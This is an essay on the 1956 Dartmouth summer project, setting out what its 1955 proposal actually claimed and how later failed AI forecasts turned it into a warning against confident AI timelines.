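# The 1956 Dartmouth summer project as a warning to AI forecasters

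## What the 1955 proposal claimed and what the summer of 1956 produced

The Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence was a workshop at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. Most accounts treat it as the start of artificial intelligence as a research field. In 1955, four scientists had written in their funding request that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Progress was much slower than the founders hoped, and people now cite their overoptimism as the Dartmouth warning against trusting confident predictions that advanced AI is near.

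Human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability, usually human-level AI, will arrive. Taking the outside view of a forecast means judging it by how similar forecasts turned out and setting aside the details of its own argument. The past cases chosen as similar are the reference class. People who give the Dartmouth warning take the outside view, because they put today's AI timelines in the same reference class as the founders' hopes of 1955. The warning's force depends partly on what the founders predicted, and the popular account of their predictions differs considerably from the 1955 proposal.

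### The proposal

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for "a 2 month, 10 man study". John McCarthy, who took the lead, was a 27-year-old assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and was one of the two engineers behind the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had founded information theory.

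McCarthy got the idea of a summer project from Defense Department workshops. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled hearing about these workshops and thinking that a lot of smart people working together could make substantial progress in a summer. The claim was therefore based on a small reference class of studies on defence topics.

The four asked for $13,500. Most of it was for people: $1,200 each for six participants whose own organisations would not pay them, $700 each for two graduate students, and $2,400 for travel and rent. The rest was for a secretary, duplicating, visitors and contingencies. (The items in the text add up to only $13,000.)

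The study was to rest on the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, can "in principle be so precisely described" that someone can build a machine to simulate it. The conjecture is bold, but it sets no date. The participants would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. In the sentence that people quote, the four said they thought that a well-chosen group of scientists, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems".

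An advance on one problem out of four would satisfy that wording, or one out of seven if "these problems" also covers the longer list that follows it. On the other hand, nothing in the text fixes how big an advance has to be before it counts as significant, so a friendly judge and a hostile one can look at the same facts and disagree. The longer list, of "aspects" of the AI problem, runs as follows:

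1. Automatic computers: how to write programs that make full use of existing machines.
2. Language: how to program a computer to use one, on the speculation that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules.
3. Neuron nets: how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts.
4. The size of a calculation: how to measure the efficiency of a calculation, since trying every possible answer in order is a bad method.
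5. Self-improvement: how a machine might improve itself.
6. Abstractions: how to classify them, and how a machine might form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity: whether creative thinking is competent thinking plus some randomness, with intuition as the guide.

The authors hedged much of this. They admitted that nobody had formulated the idea about language very precisely or worked out examples, and they called their conjecture about randomness "clearly incomplete".

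Under its first heading, the proposal acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but it said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If that is right, a summer of hard thinking by clever people is sensible to fund, but much less so if the machines are the bottleneck.

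McCarthy and colleagues each attached a statement of what they planned to work on. These statements contain very few dated forecasts, although research plans are a natural place for them. Minsky described a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions inside the model before acting. He hoped that "by summer 1956" his model of this machine would be nearly ready to program on a computer. He was therefore hoping for a design, not yet a program, before the workshop or at its start.

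Rochester wanted a machine that showed originality. He thought he could either find out how the brain produces it and copy that, or write a program to solve some class of problems that need originality. He expected that either approach would probably succeed eventually, but it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take". He added that it was too early to predict what stage his own work would be at by the next summer. Shannon proposed to start with simple environments and simple brain models and work up by easy stages, and warned that he might not be able to stay for the two months. McCarthy hoped to try to formulate an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. None of the four gave a timeline for human-level AI.

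Grace Solomonoff recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, in June 1955, and that Morison was very unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. Even Warren Weaver, the foundation's own applied mathematician, was restrained in his support, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. In a letter of 30 November 1955, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. He wrote that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and deserved "a modest gamble", but that there was "a great deal of hesitancy about risking any very substantial amount at this stage".

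### The summer

In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven planned participants. Six were to stay for the whole period, three for four weeks and two for the first two weeks. Grace Solomonoff has reconstructed the summer from participants' notes, mostly the notebooks in which Ray Solomonoff, a researcher from New York, recorded his own and other people's ideas. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout, and many of the others came for a day or less.

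Trenchard More, who came for three weeks in Rochester's place, recorded attendance for two of them. In the project's fifth week he listed the same four people throughout, including himself but not Minsky, who was supposedly there for the whole project. In the sixth week the number varied between three and seven. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, calls the project a "rolling workshop", which seems about right.

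The group never found a common project. McCarthy had told Morison that they would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations. On 7 August, with ten days left, he was still looking for a shared project and asked the others about chess. Ray Solomonoff wrote down their reactions. Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would go along with it, and so would Rochester if there was nothing better. Shannon was interested but doubted that chess had much to do with the AI problem. Arthur Samuel, who had a checkers program at IBM, thought checkers would do as well. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted more interest in his own idea, geometry.

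The most impressive work presented was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in propositional logic. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved. If it could turn an axiom or an earlier theorem into that statement by substituting terms for variables, the proof was complete. Otherwise it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B", where B was the statement to be proved, and then tried to prove A. If the statement had the form "A implies C", it could also look for a known theorem "A implies B" and then try to prove "B implies C". A search like this branches very fast, so the program used rules of thumb to drop unpromising branches. It went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and one of its proofs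 was shorter than theirs.

The Logic Theorist, though, is weak evidence of what the summer achieved. Newell and Simon began it in 1955. In January 1956 Simon told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, and that month they ran the program by hand, with Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students each holding a card and acting as one component. McCarthy calls Newell and Simon "the stars of the show" in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), but they came for only a few days and would have had their program without Dartmouth. Simon recalled that the others did not give it much attention. Samuel's work on checkers also came from outside. McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that these were the only two efforts with results from actual computer programs, while he and Minsky "had theories".

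Some later work did begin at Dartmouth. Minsky proposed a program for plane geometry that would avoid many dead ends by consulting a diagram and trying to prove only statements that were true in it. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who had not attended, started on it in September 1956 and had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy liked the way Newell and Simon represented formulas as lists but disliked their programming language. As a consultant to Gelernter, he suggested handling lists in Fortran instead, and the shortcomings of that approach led him in 1958 to Lisp, which became the usual language of AI research. He also suggested a way to reduce the search to Alex Bernstein of IBM, who was writing a chess program. Once the program found that a move lost its queen, it would stop examining the opponent's other replies, but Bernstein was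 unconvinced.

Ray Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on induction, the problem of how a machine could extrapolate from what it has seen. He asked McCarthy how one could extrapolate a long string of symbols that described real events. The next day, McCarthy asked him to suppose he had found a computer in an old house printing out that sequence. Wouldn't he bet that the next symbol it printed would be right? Solomonoff later developed this work into algorithmic probability, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to shorter descriptions of the data. Minsky credited Solomonoff's paper with turning him away from neural networks and towards symbolic methods.

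After the summer, McCarthy circulated a mailing list of people interested in the AI problem and promised them copies of a joint report, but he conceded in a 1987 note that the report never existed. He had also meant to place several papers from the summer at a symposium on information theory that September. He missed a deadline, and only the Logic Theorist paper and one by Rochester and colleagues appeared in the proceedings.

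In 1987 McCarthy wrote that there had been "no real joint work" and spoke of a "meager direct scientific result", though perhaps no more meager than that of many conferences. He thought the project's lasting contribution was naming the subject. In 2006 he said that his hope for "a breakthrough towards human-level AI" had not come true at Dartmouth, and in the 2007 interview he called the idea of substantial progress in a summer "very much over optimistic". He was recalling events from thirty and fifty years earlier, and in the 1987 note he got the size of the grant request wrong. Ray Solomonoff's harsher verdict dates from 1956, before later disappointment could colour it. He wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and that one thing he had gained from it was an "idea of how poor most thought in this field is".

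McCarthy wrote in 2006 that the project fell short partly because the grant was halved, but mainly because the participants were attached to their own research and didn't move far from it. The money seems a poor excuse, since in 1987 he doubted that the group had spent even the $7,500 it received. The timing may have mattered more, because the grant arrived in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer.

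### Three readings of the claim

Whether the 1955 claim was false depends on which claim one means. *AI prediction case study 1*, an analysis of the proposal as a forecast, sensibly recommends judging the prediction as its makers wrote it at the time and ignoring their later justifications and clarifications.

The weakest reading of the proposal's claim is that somebody would make some advance on at least one of the problems that summer. This came true if "significant" is read loosely, though a stricter reader could reasonably disagree. The Logic Theorist and the checkers program don't count, since both were under way beforehand. That leaves mainly Minsky's idea about diagrams, which bears on getting machines to solve problems reserved for humans, and Solomonoff's paper, which bears on forming generalisations. Both led to later work, but in August 1956 the first was a sketch that Minsky had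 worked through by hand in about an hour, and the second was a privately circulated paper on a project that Solomonoff had outlined in March.

The four wrote that a group could make the advance by working together, so the reading closest to their text is a joint advance. As a forecast of what the workshop would produce, that failed. The participants had no common project ten days before the end, and none after that. Strictly, the sentence is a conditional, which says that an advance is possible if a group works together for a summer. The group did not work together, so nobody tested the claim, and the summer tells us little about how far a united team would have got. But the four chose the participants, drew up the plan and asked for money on the strength of it. The mistake that McCarthy describes was mainly about people and only secondarily about machines, because the four were also predicting,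 wrongly, that a dozen busy scientists would drop their own research for two months.

Finally, the founders never promised artificial intelligence itself within a summer, a forecast that would have failed outright. The proposal's phrase "one or more of these problems" rules out that reading, and the same document contains Rochester's "years or generations". The reading is still widespread. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2024), the scientists at Dartmouth "were convinced they could solve the problem of machine intelligence" in one summer. Hertog (2026), writing in Dartmouth's own alumni magazine, attributes Minsky's sentence about having a model nearly ready for programming to McCarthy, and treats it as a sign of how bullish McCarthy was about the whole project. McCarthy probably did hope privately for more than the text stated, but a breakthrough *towards* human-level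 AI is less than human-level AI, and he did not put even that in the proposal. Simon and Minsky made forecasts of the larger kind only in the years after the workshop.

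## How later failed forecasts turned the proposal into a warning, 1957 to 2006

The 1955 proposal gave no date for human-level AI, and its reputation for overconfidence rests largely on bolder forecasts that followed. The best known came from Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and the mathematician I. J. Good. Of the three, only Minsky had signed the proposal.

### The dated forecasts

In a talk in November 1957, Simon said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he made four narrower predictions for the next ten years, which Dreyfus (1965) set out in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one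 would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

The chess forecast was off by thirty years, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In 1958 Simon had said, based on a chess program he was writing with Newell and Shaw, that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed. According to Dreyfus, that program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. The predicted theorem had not been found by 1967 either. One reviewer had announced that Gelernter's geometry program, which grew out of Minsky's idea at Dartmouth, had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus discovered that the proof, which shows that an isosceles triangle has two equal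 angles, dated from about AD 300. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to score, since Simon did not say which critics would judge the music or how to count theories.

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources. According to a 1983 history he quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess forecast late and without reaching that core, so it did not bring what the forecasters had expected.

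Good, who was also a cryptologist, forecast something larger than Simon's four achievements. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between 1972 and 1989. The guess was conditional on somebody building one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He thought such a machine could then design a better one, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science. In 1962 he proposed that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, which they would educate until it could design its own successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

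In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, plus or minus ten years. That central date was sixteen years later than the one he had given eight years earlier. The range ended in 2004, and no such machine had arrived by then. Good did state margins of error, which few other forecasters did.

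In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" makes this hard to fault. He was much bolder in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was in the 1990s, and the forecast failed.

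### Two quotations that need correcting

In his most quoted sentence, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers quote it without its context, including Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. In the original, the sentence begins with "Technologically". The next begins with "Economically" and lists the jobs where people would keep their greatest advantage, including some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some unprogrammed problem solving and services that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI.

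In the passage about jobs, Simon was applying the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people keep the tasks where the machines' lead over them is smallest. That holds even if the machines are better at everything, so the passage doesn't soften his claim about what machines could do. Haigh (2023), in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, quotes another 1960 passage in which Simon expected the technical capability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". Although Simon did not predict that people would be out of work by 1980, he does seem to have predicted, wrongly, that machines would be able to do the work.

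The second quotation is less reliable. It comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a 1997 book still called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

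The reporter was too careless for the quotation to be usable as evidence, even though Minsky had an obvious motive for denying a forecast that would look silly, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether a copy of the rebuttal survived. Dropping the quotation removes the most extreme number from the record and leaves the 1967 forecast, which Minsky published under his own name.

### What other researchers expected

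These forecasts are famous partly because they are extreme. Most early publications in the field contain no forecast of human-level AI, and the optimists met resistance in person. At a 1961 panel, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

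Claude Shannon, another of the proposal's four signatories, is hard to classify as an optimist or a sceptic. Mitchell quotes him as saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser, who doesn't mention that remark, counts Shannon among the sceptics, because in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Perhaps he changed his mind, or perhaps the robot he had in mind in 1961 was less intelligent than a person.

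The first survey came in 1972. Donald Michie, who ran the leading British AI laboratory at Edinburgh, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that (the figures are rounded). The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022. By 1992 the first group had proved too optimistic, but the largest group had put human-level AI beyond 2022. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. A survey from 1962, before the disappointments, would be more useful, but there isn't one.

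### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The most substantial early criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, had hired him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. According to Brey (2001), his job was to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led at RAND, and they vigorously attacked his evaluation.

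Dreyfus examined game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found early, dramatic success on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns. Pattern recognition had been difficult from the start. He measured the failures against the researchers' own expectations.

Games show how a method can work on a small problem and fail on a larger one. A program can choose a move by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, then picking the line of play that ends best. This works well in checkers, where a program can look as many as twenty moves ahead because there are only two kinds of move, captures are compulsory and the pieces block each other. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion.

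A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. A program can drop unpromising branches early, but every rule for doing so that Dreyfus knew of either threw away some good moves or left the tree growing too fast. A rule against losing the queen, for example, would save a great deal of work but miss every good queen sacrifice. Newell had suggested that the machine look for such sacrifices occasionally, at random. Dreyfus replied that it ought to look for them when they were relevant, and no one knew how to program that. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that human players consider fewer than a hundred positions for a move. Dreyfus thought players first notice that some part of the board looks interesting, and only then start counting out moves.

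Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus objected that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree could have claimed "tangible progress" toward a moon landing. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell credits to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that success with a simple system is the first step on a continuum that ends in full intelligence. Bar-Hillel had seen it in his own field, where quick early results convinced many researchers that a working system was close, although the many problems they had solved were only the easiest ones.

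Early successes sometimes do lead to the final goal, so calling an inference a first-step fallacy doesn't refute it without a separate reason to think that progress will stop short. Dreyfus knew this. He argued that people take in a situation as a whole, tell what is essential from what isn't, and tolerate ambiguity, and that no list of explicit rules could reproduce these abilities. Seymour Papert of MIT, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. Papert found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess.

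Both men were partly right. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but when he read the 1965 paper he found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus also wrote that the harder kinds of intelligent activity would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort". Deep Blue won at chess on digital hardware, largely by searching vastly more positions, and Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, notes that neural networks now outperform people at games, translation and pattern recognition. Those networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, which fits Dreyfus's diagnosis, but they also run on digital computers.

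### How the field taught itself caution

The first pressure on the field was the loss of funding. In 1966 a US government committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon, and the government stopped paying for translation research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill strongly criticized AI in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had been AI's largest backer, but that same year Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military purpose.

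Haigh disputes popular histories that call what followed the first "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence collapse together, and blame it on broken promises. The council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, and Congress acted out of Vietnam-era worries about military influence on universities. Meanwhile, the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The cuts hurt the few famous laboratories whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why AI researchers remember the decade as a disaster.

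Researchers became much more careful about dates. When John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, his goal, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the job needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. One large collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The collection is incomplete, but the contrast with the 1960s is probably real.

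Excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. In 1984 a panel of researchers and funders met at the field's main American conference to ask whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", Japan abandons its big computing project, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He called this the "AI Winter". He did not think it very likely, but he wanted the field to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

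Roger Schank, also of Yale, admitted to an overoptimistic forecast of his own. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could keep his promises in ten years. "I haven't done them," he now said, and he wondered whether fifty years would be enough. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University was less worried. He doubted that disappointed customers would walk away, since they would still have got something useful and would become better informed.

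He was too hopeful. The expert systems proved brittle outside the cases their rules covered, and by the end of the decade an AI winter had begun, one that Haigh accepts as real. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. The failed promises this time were mostly commercial claims about narrow programs, so the episode is weaker evidence about AI timelines than the failures of the 1960s.

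At a July 2006 Dartmouth conference for the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, McCarthy said the workshop had not lived up to his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". In his written account from the same year, he instead gave the participants' attachment to their own research as the main reason. A better-organised summer could have fixed that problem, but not the difficulty of AI. The written account also supports the view that AI was harder than expected, since McCarthy still saw no "well accepted plausible plan for reaching human-level AI" fifty years on.

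Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, told the anniversary conference that people could be confident that a machine would pass for human in conversation within 25 years. Two days later McCarthy spoke on a panel of the field's founders. Chao and Aggarwal's notes on his talk, in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), include the question of when human-level AI will arrive, followed by the words "Kurzweil's blunder".

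## What the warning argues and who uses it

In 2006, Kurzweil's forecast still had 25 years to run, so anyone who called it a blunder then needed grounds other than the outcome. People who cite Dartmouth against today's AI timelines also need other grounds, and they rely on at least three different arguments, often without saying which.

The track-record argument is that confident forecasts of advanced AI have usually failed, so the next one will probably fail too. Dartmouth is the earliest example but a weak one, since Simon and Minsky later made clearer and worse forecasts. The early-success argument is that success with one program is a poor guide to how hard the rest of the problem will be. The Logic Theorist proved theorems in 1956, but human-level AI was still at least half a century away. This argument is closely related to the first-step fallacy. The expertise argument is that knowing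 the field does not protect a forecaster from error. It depends on Dartmouth more than the other two do, because the proposal's four signatories knew as much about computing as almost anyone alive at the time.

The track-record argument counts only against optimists. But if expertise doesn't protect forecasters from error, an expert who is sure that human-level AI is a century away should also be less sure.

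### The record of past forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, used Dartmouth as a cautionary example in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. He called it "a genuine mistake" that the founders wrote that a significant advance "can be made" in a summer, rather than "might be". He argued that they were making a specific guess about how hard the problem was and how long it would take, and that such a guess is unlikely to be right without evidence. He would not have objected to "might", since the founders had no earlier failures to learn from.

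This is a little harsh, because the founders' sentence begins "We think" and is conditional on a group working together. But the proposal gives very little reason to believe that about a summer would be enough, rather than five years.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the founders did not mention safety, even to dismiss it, although they hoped to build machines that improve themselves. He did not criticize them for this. They were writing before Chernobyl and the Asilomar conference on the risks of biotechnology, and he declined to say whether the later habit of asking about risks was an improvement.

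Yudkowsky agreed with most observers that AI is hard, but he thought the field's broken promises showed how easily people believe they understand AI when they don't. He pointed out that building a star from hydrogen is also hard, yet astronomers are not known for promising to do it. He was mainly worried about a designer who wrongly believes that a powerful AI will be friendly. He did not conclude that advanced AI was far off, and in the same chapter he judged sharp jumps in machine intelligence to be likely.

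He added that newspapers never reported the caution of the wiser researchers, who promised nothing. That is a problem for the track-record argument, because the famous forecasts are mostly rash ones. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a much broader collection. Two researchers from the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date for human-level AI. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year if the forecaster gave one with a 50% probability, and the median expert's answer if the source was a group. Some forecasters had only dated a partial AI or a superintelligent one, and he used those dates unchanged. He had to use his judgement to date phrases such as "within thirty years". He also sorted the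 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts.

The experts' dates did not cluster or even look different from those of journalists and amateurs, as they should have if the experts knew something useful. Expert forecasts were often fifty years apart. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The fifteen forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

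Armstrong and Sotala also tested the cynical theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

These results support the expertise argument better than the track-record argument. Some of the experts' forecasts were fifty years apart, so whenever human-level AI arrives, many of them must be far too early or far too late. The failed forecasts are harder to interpret, because there were only fifteen and no forecast in the collection could have succeeded when human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. The common guess of about twenty years may well have come from habit, but it will be correct when someone makes it twenty years before human-level AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that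 people should be much less certain about any AI timeline, but not that the dates should be later.

### Why capable people got it wrong

Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Research on expert judgement suggests that the type of task matters more than the type of expert. People do well on repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, especially when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have to wait twenty years to find out.

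The founders at least had feedback about computing. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, classed the Dartmouth proposal as a plan, meaning a forecast that people will reach a goal if they take certain steps. The plan rested on expert judgement and, less obviously, on the outside view. The founders were used to solving complicated problems by making a simple model and then improving it. The problems of AI looked similar, so they expected the same approach to work. Armstrong and his colleagues admit that this reconstruction is partly subjective. If it is correct, the outside view misled the founders because they chose the wrong reference class. This is awkward for people who give the Dartmouth warning, because they are also taking the outside view.

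In 1955 the founders' confidence was reasonable. Some of them had built working machines or programming languages. They had divided the problem sensibly and knew that trying every possible answer was hopeless. Logic and information theory had advanced quickly, and computers were already doing mathematics that only very skilled people could do. Nobody had a strong reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

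A critic could still have objected that formal models might have succeeded so far only because people had tried them on the easiest problems. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues thought this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right, and that the Dartmouth proposal needed only more humility and qualifiers.

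Even so, they wrote, "Rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong". They attributed the error to the founders' trust in everyday concepts. The founders understood these concepts informally, could formalize part of that understanding, and assumed the rest would follow. The three authors also compared the founders with Dreyfus, who had no background in AI. By any reasonable measure the founders should have been the more reliable forecasters, but Dreyfus was. This is the clearest form of the expertise argument, though it rests on a single comparison between people who are famous partly because of how things turned out.

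The verdict "so wrong" suits the proposal's tone but is unfair to what it actually says. Armstrong and colleagues reached that verdict because the tasks in the proposal were much harder than the founders had claimed and were still unfinished in 2014. But the founders had promised to make an advance on at least one task, not to complete all of them.

A reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, an earlier version of the analysis, replied that the proposal was more like a project estimate than a long-range forecast, because the founders had stated a scope, a staff and a schedule. The right reference class would then be ambitious scientific and industrial projects, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Planners of such projects often start from the deadline and the budget and fit the estimate to them. That would explain why the founders settled on a summer, when academics are free.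 If this explanation is right, Dartmouth would be better evidence about grant applications than about AI timelines.

In 2021, Mitchell described four fallacies that people were still committing and that led to overconfidence about AI. One is the first-step fallacy, the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum. Her examples include Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, all of which people had described as steps towards something larger.

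Another is to assume that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that the reverse is often true. Getting a computer to play checkers well is fairly easy, but giving it a one-year-old's perception and mobility is very difficult. People don't notice how much work their brains do to see or walk, so they leave it out of their estimates. Armstrong and colleagues thought the founders had misjudged the difficulty of English in the same way.

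The third fallacy is to take names too literally. In 1976 Drew McDermott complained that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. He recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood anything. Mitchell also applied this to the names of tests. A program can beat people on a test of "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without being able to read in the ordinary sense.

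Finally, Mitchell disputed the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, and that a computer could therefore have it without anything like a body. Newell and Simon had built their research on a version of this idea, and she thought nearly all later AI researchers had taken it for granted.

All of these errors except the first-step fallacy come from intuitions and habits of speech that experts share with everyone else, which helps to explain why expertise protects so little against them. But a forecaster can reason badly and still be right about the date, so we can't tell when human-level AI will arrive by finding a fallacy in a forecast. Some of Mitchell's examples are also dated. In mid-2021, before ChatGPT, she listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected.

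### The warning in recent use

Popular writers usually present the warning as the track-record argument and credit the founders with a stronger claim than they made. The University of Sydney article from 2024 puts Dartmouth under the heading "The overconfidence trap" and treats it as the start of several cycles of hype and disappointment. In October 2025 Brendan Dixon, a software architect, reviewed a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his Mind Matters review, *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*, Dixon says the founders thought an artificial mind would be so easy to create that they set aside only a summer for it. He quotes the proposal's opening paragraph, including the words "one or more of these problems", and then writes, "They failed." Dixon used Dartmouth to introduce a sceptical review of Yudkowsky, who had himself used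 it nearly twenty years earlier to argue that people underestimate the danger.

Silva makes a similar slip in the blog post *We Have Been Here Before*. The post quotes the conjecture that a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence, and adds that the founders thought they could meaningfully achieve "this" in a summer. Their claim about the summer was much smaller. The forum post *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* suggests how such mistakes spread. Its author had known the proposal only for its "absurd optimism", then read the whole document and was impressed.

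The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, is a more careful sceptic and hardly needs the warning to make his case. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks 2026), he mentions the 1956 workshop only to show how long he has been in the field. In an essay on the origins of AI, he describes the proposal and says researchers have "hardly even gotten started", but his argument rests mainly on the work that remains.

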